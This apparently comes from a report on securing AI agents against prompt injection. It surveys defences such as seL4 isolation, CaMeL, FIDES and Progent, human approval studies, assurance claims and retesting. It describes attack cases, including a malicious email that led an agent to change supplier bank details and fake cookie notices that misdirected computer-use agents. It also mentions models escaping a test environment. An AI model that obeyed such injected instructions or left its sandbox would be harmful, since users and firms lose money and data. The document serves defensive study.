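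Some properties of sequences of tools can still be checked completely. If none of the tools available to a role can send anything out of the company, no sequence of those tools can either. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a team of five agents that pays a firm's suppliers. One agent reads suppliers' emails, and the others check invoices, approve payments, make payments and coordinate the work.

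Alhindi starts from Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, reach private data, and change something or send something out. Each of the five agents obeys the rule on its own. But they also pass text to one another, so Alhindi's program draws a graph of every route that text can take. *R*(*U*) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and *R*(*P*) is the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent in both sets can also change something. Four of the five agents fail this test.

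Alhindi then ran the team 40 times with a malicious email in the mailbox. The hidden note reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in seven of them the coordinator changed a supplier's bank details. To fix this, Alhindi replaced the agent that read the emails with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no bank details changed.

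The graph covers every route, however many steps it has, but it shows only where text could go. Only the live runs showed how often the attack worked. The method also needs a team whose members and connections are fixed in advance, because the graph changes if agents can create other agents while they work.

### The NCSC's "confusable deputy"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has made a general case for limiting what a system can do. The argument comes from its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. (The agency doesn't disclose most surnames.)

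In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web page field and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat anything typed there as data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. If a recruiter's model reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, it processes that instruction like any other text. Training and filters can make the model less likely to obey, but they don't give it an enforced boundary.

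David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using privileges that the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so developers should assume that someone will confuse it and should limit the damage that could result. In the worst case, a successful injection is like giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. Safeguards that don't depend on a language model should therefore restrict what those tools can do. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model.

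David C likes the simplicity of a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While the email assistant reads a stranger's message, it could do only what the stranger could do, so it could not open private files. It also could not reply with information from those files, even if the user asked it to. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit" agents.

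Withholding a permission works even against attacks that testers have not tried. Attack success rates have fallen a long way and may be low enough for some products, but they are estimates based on the attacks tested, so they cannot provide the same guarantee.

### How CaMeL and its successors work

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is one of the best-known attempts to put such limits into practice. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

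1. One model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a second model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return an answer, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, and is therefore untrusted.
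5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address isn't on the user's list of trusted recipients, it can ask the user for approval.

A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step, because the program was complete before either model saw the email. It could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 was vulnerable to this substitution, which CaMeL is meant to catch by recording where each value came from.

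*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes another design, FIDES, which labels every piece of data by whether it is confidential and whether it comes from a trusted source. Once untrusted text enters the main model's conversation, the software can block any consequential action. To keep the agent useful, FIDES can store untrusted text where the main model can't read it and have a second model answer narrow questions about it.

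Progent is closer to the permission table, since it checks each tool call, including details such as the recipient, against rules for the task. Alhindi's design uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the rest of the computer). Each agent runs in its own compartment and can reach only the tools the kernel has connected to it.

| Design | What ordinary code enforces | What people have to get right |
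|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The steps of the plan, and where each value may go | The policies, and the user's own request |
| FIDES | Which actions may follow from untrusted or confidential data | The labels and the policies |
| Progent | Which tools the agent may call, and with what details | The rules, which a language model can also write |
| Alhindi's seL4 design | Which tools and other agents each agent can reach | The list of connections, and the tools themselves |

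FIDES shows how much these designs depend on their policies. It stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tasks when it had suitable policies, but attacks got through when the policy checks were off, even though the rest of the design was in place.

Alhindi tested the seL4 design on two of AgentDojo's four task sets. Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent could call every tool and in 7% when it could call only the tools the task needed. The model attempted 2,095 forbidden calls under attack, and the kernel blocked all of them. The permissions were close to ideal because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's solution to each task. A company usually has to set permissions before it knows what users will ask for, so it would probably grant broader permissions and more attacks would succeed.

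### The loss of usefulness

These limits also stop some legitimate work, and estimates of how much vary widely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs using figures from their developers. The loss was modest for CaMeL, which completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an agent without it.

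Later tests by other teams were much less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attempted attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL cut the agent's usefulness by more than half with the small model GPT-4o-mini. Both papers propose rival designs, so their results call for some caution. *MetaPermit* (2026), which also proposes a rival design, suggests that the choice of model matters too, because some models don't reliably write the kind of program CaMeL needs.

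*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most severe result. Its 60 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new, such as a shopping site's request to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. GPT-4o completed 53% without a defence, 7% with Progent, and 30% with DRIFT, which some of the same researchers had worked on. CaMeL also had a 0% attack success rate on these tasks, but this means little for an agent that completed none of them.

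According to Li and colleagues, the two benchmarks differ so much because only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. CaMeL settles the plan before reading any outside text, so it is bound to struggle when that text determines what to do next. A company can therefore estimate how much usefulness it would lose by looking at what its users ask for. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on the contents of an email. Narisetty and colleagues mention one exception, a request to read an email and, if it proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar.

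Fixed plans are harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepares for many possibilities, such as a cookie notice that may or may not appear. The plans average about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the design kept 57% of the unprotected agent's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts worked, and 28% with one attempt. Results depended mostly on the model that wrote the plan, so newer models may well lose less performance.

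### A model with two possible outputs

The hot dog app from *AI Safety Is a Category Error* is the extreme case of these limits, because it has only two possible outputs. Suppose a company replaces the email assistant with a classifier that labels each message "urgent" or "not urgent", and the software rejects any other output. Testers can now check everything the model can cause, because there are only two cases. Even an attacker with complete control of the model could only choose which of the two labels each message gets.

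Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the same idea inside a larger system. An agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself sent to accounts, but it can't make the agent open or send anything else.

A complete check of the outputs doesn't show that the answers are right. If the label "not urgent" hides a message until Monday, an attacker who gets an urgent message labeled that way could make someone miss a contract deadline.

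The classifier also can't summarise an email or draft a reply. Most companies want an assistant for these jobs, so they will accept a longer list of outputs and a weaker guarantee.

### Harm from permitted actions

A permission check establishes that the assistant may send mail to a customer, but not that a particular message is a good idea. In Alhindi's AgentDojo tests, every attack that succeeded against the restricted agent used only tools that the user's task required. About half used the payment tool, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and made the attacker the recipient.

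More detailed rules can close part of this gap, for instance by allowing payments only to known suppliers. They work less well on the content of messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A fixed plan prevents a hidden instruction in the calendar from changing the recipient, but the instruction could still change what the email says. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that when a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injection can send private data in a plausible-looking message.

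Foerster and colleagues found an equivalent problem with fixed plans for computer use. The attacker can't add a branch to the plan, but can mislead the model that reads the screen so that the agent follows the wrong branch. In their tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice sent the agent to a website the attacker chose. Checking the page's code prevented this for some types of advertisement but not others.

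Some harms involve no action beyond reading and writing text, which the assistant has permission to do. For example, a poisoned document can make its summary misleading. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL explicitly excludes this problem.

### Mistakes in the lists and the code

An exhaustive check covers only the cases on its list. If the company connected a thirteenth tool last month and nobody added it to the table, all 144 cases can pass while the new tool has no restrictions. Testers should compare the list with what is running in the system. The expected answers can also be wrong, for instance if someone gave temporary workers access to confidential mail by mistake.

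Labels can fail in the same way. Narisetty and colleagues report that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing them by hand as error-prone. A language model can write and update the rules instead, but it may relax them after reading an attacker's text, so the limits again depend on a model that can be tricked.

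The code that enforces the rules can also have flaws, like the one that let OpenAI's models out of their test environment. CaMeL's developers showed that its interpreter can leak information indirectly, through how a program behaves rather than through the values it passes on. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing CaMeL's Python-like language, which makes such leaks hard to analyse, with one designed for security.

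seL4 is attractive because it is small, at about 10,000 lines, and has machine-checked mathematical proofs that it enforces its access rules. The proofs apply to particular versions and hardware, and assume that the hardware works and the computer starts up correctly. Alhindi's prototype falls outside them, because it used a test version of the kernel on a simulated processor. It also relied on unverified tools, drivers and set-up code. A company that advertises a "formally verified" agent should say which of these parts the proof covers.

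### Careless approval

Many systems are designed to ask the user for approval when the rules don't give a clear answer. The list of actions that need approval is finite, so testers can check that the system asks every time, though they can't check in advance how people will answer.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

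| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

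More information clearly helped, but even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Real users might do worse than any of these groups, because far fewer than half of their requests would be attacks, so they would have less reason to be alert.

Users also get tired of being asked for approval. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Others involved prompts that showed a command without its effect, such as a request to run a script whose contents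 the user couldn't see.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code produced 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox. Security then depends more on the sandbox being configured correctly. Leaving out the wrong questions is also risky. In a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions when users were asked only about amounts and new payees. Actions that users were no longer asked about accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points.

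Software can take over some of these decisions. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file, so it can identify the invoice rows in the attachment. When the monitor could block actions itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor detected 89.2% of the violations in their tests, so it doesn't give a complete answer as a permission table does.

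Despite these problems, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed relied more on users' approval than on fixed rules. Often the only alternative was to let another language model decide.

### When a weakness in the model still matters

Tight permissions make the model's resistance to attacks matter less, but it still affects how often attacks succeed within those permissions. Alhindi measured this by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The kernel blocked most of the attacks, but 67 of 249 (27%) succeeded. With the real model and the same permissions, 7% succeeded. Much of the difference comes from attacks that the model ignored or failed to carry out. A model that is easier to fool could raise the rate towards 27% under the same permissions.

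The model's resistance also matters when untrusted text is labeled as trusted. CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's message as trusted, so if an employee pastes a stranger's email into the chat, any instructions hidden in it are treated as the user's own. The labels would therefore not make up for Claude Opus 5.5's weakness to attacks in pasted text.

For the email assistant, permission checks can settle whether a temporary worker's session can ever forward confidential mail, but not whether a summary is misleading or a reply to an approved customer contains something the customer shouldn't see. To test for those problems, the company still has to attack the model and the finished product, and the results depend on how good the attackers are.

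## Stating the result and keeping it true of the system in service

Suppose the company behind the email assistant has finished its tests and wants to tell customers that "the assistant is secure against prompt injection". Nobody could check this claim, because it doesn't specify which version of the assistant, which attackers or when. It is also stronger than any number of failed attacks can support. A useful assurance claim describes what the evidence shows to be secure, against whom and under which conditions, so readers can check it and tell when it stops applying.

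### What a claim has to name

According to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, which appears on a researcher's own website, a strong claim gives its object and scope, the threat model, the evidence and the threshold for a pass. For a security test, this means stating at least:

- the version of the model and of the assistant's own software
- the configuration, including the standing instructions, tools and permissions
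- the safeguards, and whether each one was on or off
- the attackers that the testers imitated, what they knew and what they could reach
- the number and kind of attempts, including whether the attackers could adapt
- anything the testers left out
- the date of the test

With invented numbers, the company's claim might become:

> In November 2026, an outside team attacked version 3.2 of the assistant. The assistant ran on a fixed version of its model, with its standard instructions, tools and permissions, and with the incoming-mail filter on. The testers approved every request for confirmation, as a careless user might. They hid instructions in the body of emails in 300 scenarios, and could revise each attack up to ten times after seeing the assistant's response. Private mail reached the attacker in four of the 300 scenarios. The team did not test attachments, shared files, malicious employees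 or stolen passwords. In a separate test, the permission software returned the correct result for all 144 combinations of tool, role and class of data. These results do not cover later changes to the assistant.

This statement is less reassuring than the original, but customers can use it. A law firm that receives most of its documents as attachments would learn that nobody had tested its main risk. Customers can also see that the permission check covered every case on its list, while the attacks were only a sample. Four leaks in 300 scenarios is a rate of 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 3.4% that applies only to similar scenarios and attackers.

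The claim still lacks a pass mark. VentureBeat advises companies to set one and keep an agent out of service if it falls short. The company should choose the mark before the test, because otherwise it could set the limit at five leaks after seeing the four.

Some details, such as how the four successful attacks worked, may have to stay private, at least until the company fixes the weaknesses. The *Safety-Claim Audit Framework* accepts legitimate redactions as long as readers can see where someone made a judgement and what information is missing.

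### Labelling a claim with its level

A claim should also state whether the evidence comes from the model or the deployed system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about alignment and distinguishes four levels of evidence: the model's trained properties, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions with users over several turns, and its behaviour within an organisation's workflow and rules.

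They write a deployed system's behaviour as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is what surrounds the model (such as its prompt, memory and tools) and *C* is the context, including the users and the people who oversee it. Testing *M* alone can't determine *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference. For example, two hospitals could use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. If one hospital's software makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines first, the two systems will behave differently, but a test of the model can't show which is which.

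Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined what existing benchmarks measure. Two trained coders scored ten influential benchmarks, plus one that tests AI judges, on eight aspects of how a system works with its users. They later added five more. None of the 16 measured whether a model helps users check its answers. Only one gave even partial credit for users' control over how the model reaches an answer.

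How a benchmark used its data mattered more than where the data came from. Chatbot Arena partly covered four of the eight aspects, but Arena-Hard, which filters prompts from Chatbot Arena, partly covered only one.

This audit concerns alignment, and resistance to attack wasn't among its eight aspects, so it doesn't show that security benchmarks have the same gaps. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of aspects would have produced a different audit. Their argument about *M*, *S* and *C* still applies to security, because permissions are part of *S*.

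They also tested three models in four set-ups, using 180 transcripts. One set-up included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar result that is closer to security. In realistic office tasks without an attacker, adding a policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A claim about the benefit of such a policy therefore has to specify the model as well.

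One objection is that only model-level tests can cover many models cheaply and allow comparisons between developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that validity shouldn't be sacrificed for comparability, and propose testing different models in the same standard set-ups. They also want each paper to state which deployed configurations its evidence supports. This is probably the easiest part of their proposal to adopt, because it requires no extra testing, only that developers label model-level results as such.

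### What developers disclose about prompt injection

In May 2026, VentureBeat compared what four large developers had published about prompt injection and found that no two disclosures were alike. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four surfaces. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, 0.963, for resistance to known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. Google said Gemini 3 was more resistant but gave no figure. Meta published results for its safeguards on AgentDojo, but none for a model on a particular product surface.

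OpenAI's score was down from 0.998 for an earlier model, GPT-5.4-thinking, which means the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI didn't describe the drop as a regression, whereas Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had done worse than its predecessor in coding.

OpenAI has disclosed more since then. It dropped the connector test from its September card for Astra because recent models score too close to the maximum for the test to be useful. In the company's newer test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also includes results from Gray Swan's benchmark, including the effect of repeated attempts.

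The table compares the September cards with Google's and Meta's disclosures as of May, which may be out of date.

| Developer and product | Surfaces with published results | Effect of repeated attempts | Safeguards during the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Coding, computer use, browser, tool use | Yes | On and off for coding, computer use and browser |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Coding, computer use, tool use | Yes | On for Gray Swan's benchmark |
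| Google, Gemini 3 (May 2026) | None | No | No figures |
| Meta, Llama (May 2026) | Agent tasks in AgentDojo | No | On and off |

Anthropic and OpenAI both published newer cards in November. Anthropic's also has a section on prompt injection, as Mowshowitz's commentary shows.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both report the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra, and Anthropic's July card reported 2.0% for Opus 5. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the two companies' cards give different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

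Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from one round of the contest, and OpenAI used 1,810 from two rounds. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A claim that cites this benchmark should therefore give the round and the set of attacks as well as the benchmark's name.

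System cards change too. By 29 September, OpenAI had listed six revisions to a card it published on 3 September. One corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, and in another the company said it had updated some of its alignment tests. None of the listed changes concerned the prompt injection scores, but anyone who cites a card should give the date of the version they read.

VentureBeat recommends treating a surface with no published figure as untested. This would help correct the incentive to withhold results. Anthropic's published figure of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in a browser attracted attention, while a developer that published nothing had no bad figure to explain.

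Outsiders still can't easily check the published figures. In a separate position paper, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the material needed to evaluate claims about the safety of advanced AI is routinely missing, and that the NeurIPS research conference should require reproducibility standards for papers that make such claims. Publishing prompt injection attacks in full would let developers train on them and criminals reuse them. Giving the attacks to an independent tester might be a reasonable compromise.

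### Whether the tested version is the one in service

A detailed claim is of little use if customers can't tell whether the system they use is the one that the developer tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examined public documentation from 13 providers. Seven develop models, and six host them for others. The paper's "chain-of-custody" criterion requires three things:

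1. a specific version of whatever the provider evaluated
2. an identifier in the API that tells customers which version they are using
3. a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims

None of the 13 providers met the full criterion. The paper also reports four small probes of deployed systems. One looked at safe responses that redirect the user instead of refusing, which a test that counts only refusals could misclassify. Another found differences between endpoints (the addresses software sends requests to) for DeepSeek V3. A third found that behaviour within one deployment varied with the language of the request. The last repeated requests over 30 days to look for changes, using settings meant to remove randomness.

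The probes can't identify the cause of these differences. A change over the 30 days might come from new weights, a revised system prompt, a different filter or a change in how the provider routes requests. The paper's title is also stronger than its evidence. The audit shows that outsiders can't establish from public documents whether the evaluated and deployed versions match, so they may often match.

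*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a separate audit of nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers offered versioned identifiers, and seven of them published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had evaluated and that customers could call. However, some of Anthropic's scores for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version answering their requests was the one in the safety document.

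A model can change while its identifier stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases over 19 months under the single identifier "deepseek-chat". *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness tests, documents a case in which Google replaced one Gemini model with another without changing the identifier. When the study's researchers returned to the models they had tested in September 2025 a year later, only OpenAI's original model was still available under its identifier.

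Results can also depend on who hosts the model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't. A company that moves its email assistant from one to the other could therefore get different results with the same model. Hosts may also run a model at lower numerical precision to save computing power, which can affect its behaviour, but only one of the seven hosts disclosed the precision for each model.

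The host Replicate offers better identification by labeling each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from the deployment's contents. A tester can record the hash and later check that the same version is still in service. The customer still has to trust the host to report the hash honestly because, as *Trust from afar* points out, API access alone doesn't reveal which model is answering. That paper used GPT-2, a small older model, to test ways of detecting a substituted model. It concludes that statistical tests can't rule out a provider switching models during an audit, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof to each response.

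Contracts can also limit testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competing products in ways that might discourage it. They propose legal protection for good-faith tests in the public interest. Most of these clauses probably aren't aimed at a company testing its own email assistant, but the company should check the terms before publishing comparisons.

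Because the audit relied on public information, a developer with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. One person did the scoring, though a second researcher checked the evidence. For the email assistant, the company should choose a fixed version where the developer offers one, record the version's identifier with every test, and ask for notice of changes to the filters and other parts it can't see.

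### What should trigger a retest

Some changes are under the company's control. These are the main ones for the email assistant:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may follow instructions that the old model ignored | All the saved attacks, plus new ones adapted to this model |
| New tool | A successful injection can do something new | The permission table with the new tool added, and attacks that try to misuse the tool |
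| Wider permission | A weakness that used to be harmless may cause a leak | The whole permission table, and attacks that fooled the model before but did no damage |
| New data source | Hidden instructions have another way in | Attacks that arrive through that source |
| New or changed filter | It may miss old attacks or interfere with other safeguards | Attacks with the filter on and off, and ordinary mail |

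The third row is a good reason to keep records of attacks that fooled the model but caused no harm.

A retest can also show that security has improved. A claim based on Anthropic's old browser safeguards for Opus 4.5 would have made the product look much worse than it was with the improved ones.

Companies also need a rule for how much testing to do after a change. Abraham and Bucknall note that official rules don't clearly define terms like "material change", and propose three triggers, each with its own duty. A large change in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour across a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a system prompt, filter, tool or routing rule, would require the provider to disclose it within a fixed period.

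The third duty seems too light for security if disclosure is all that happens. Giving an agent a new tool can turn a harmless prompt injection into a theft without changing the model's abilities. Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative, and acknowledge that providers might tune their systems to the reference prompts while behaviour changes on other prompts.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, recommends testing every update on two sets of requests, one that stays the same and one that is new. It measures drift as

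*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)]

where *x* is a request and *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose the company replays 500 saved emails after changing a filter, and the outcome changes for 15 of them. *D* is then 3%. If the new filter blocks 12 attacks that used to work but lets through three that used to fail, the update has improved the average and opened three new ways in. Someone has to inspect all 15 cases, because *D* counts improvements and failures alike.

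The measure also misses changes within an outcome. If both versions answer a customer but the new version's answer includes a colleague's private address, *D* doesn't change. *RADE* therefore recommends checking the content of answers separately.

OpenAI tested Astra by repeating jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then running new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The repeated jailbreaks show whether an old weakness has returned, but a model can withstand all of them and still have new weaknesses.

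Testing before an update can't replace testing afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML 2026 paper, concludes that standard tests of a model's visible responses can't reliably show whether the model will stay aligned after an update. This result also concerns alignment, but it would be unwise to assume that resistance to attack is more likely to survive an update.

The problem is harder for a model that keeps learning while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with today's usual practice, where a coding assistant's weights stay frozen for months after its evaluation. If the assistant learned continually, no single moment would mark the change from the tested version to a new one. The company would need to test on a schedule or limit what the assistant could learn between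 tests.

### Continuous testing and who can afford it

A claim can go out of date even if the assistant doesn't change, because attackers learn new techniques. This is part of NIST's case for replacing a "one and done" security model with continuous monitoring and updating. NIST bases its case on Vassilev's proof, but continued testing would be justified without it, because several products with perfect scores later failed against a better attacker.

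The obvious objection to constant testing is its cost. Vassilev concedes that it "may be expensive" and calls this the price of even partial security. A large developer can employ a permanent red team, but a 20-person company that sells an email assistant probably can't. Even updating a filter can be a burden. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes the checks before a new version of a detection system is released as "lengthy, expensive, and extensive".

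That framework's remedy is to keep every version of a filter unchanged and run several versions side by side. Engineers can release a new version while customers stay on the old one, and can quickly switch back if something goes wrong. This makes updates safer and less urgent to check, but a customer who stays on an old filter remains exposed to any attack it misses.

The objection is strongest against hiring skilled attackers after every small change, and much weaker against automated checks. Once the company has written down the right answers for its 144 permission cases, repeating the whole check takes very little computing. Replaying a few hundred saved attacks takes more, but it doesn't need a specialist each time. The company could then use the outside red team only for a new model or a major new permission, and perhaps for one scheduled test a year.

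Small companies also depend on the model's developer to keep searching for new attacks. This works only if the developer tells its customers about changes, and the audits found that public documentation often has too little information to connect a change with an earlier test.

A company that can't afford to repeat its attack tests can put an expiry date on the claim based on them, and withdraw that claim sooner if it replaces the model. It can still recheck the permission table and keep making the narrower claim about what the assistant is permitted to do. If it also removes the assistant's permission to send mail, it will have less to retest after the next update.
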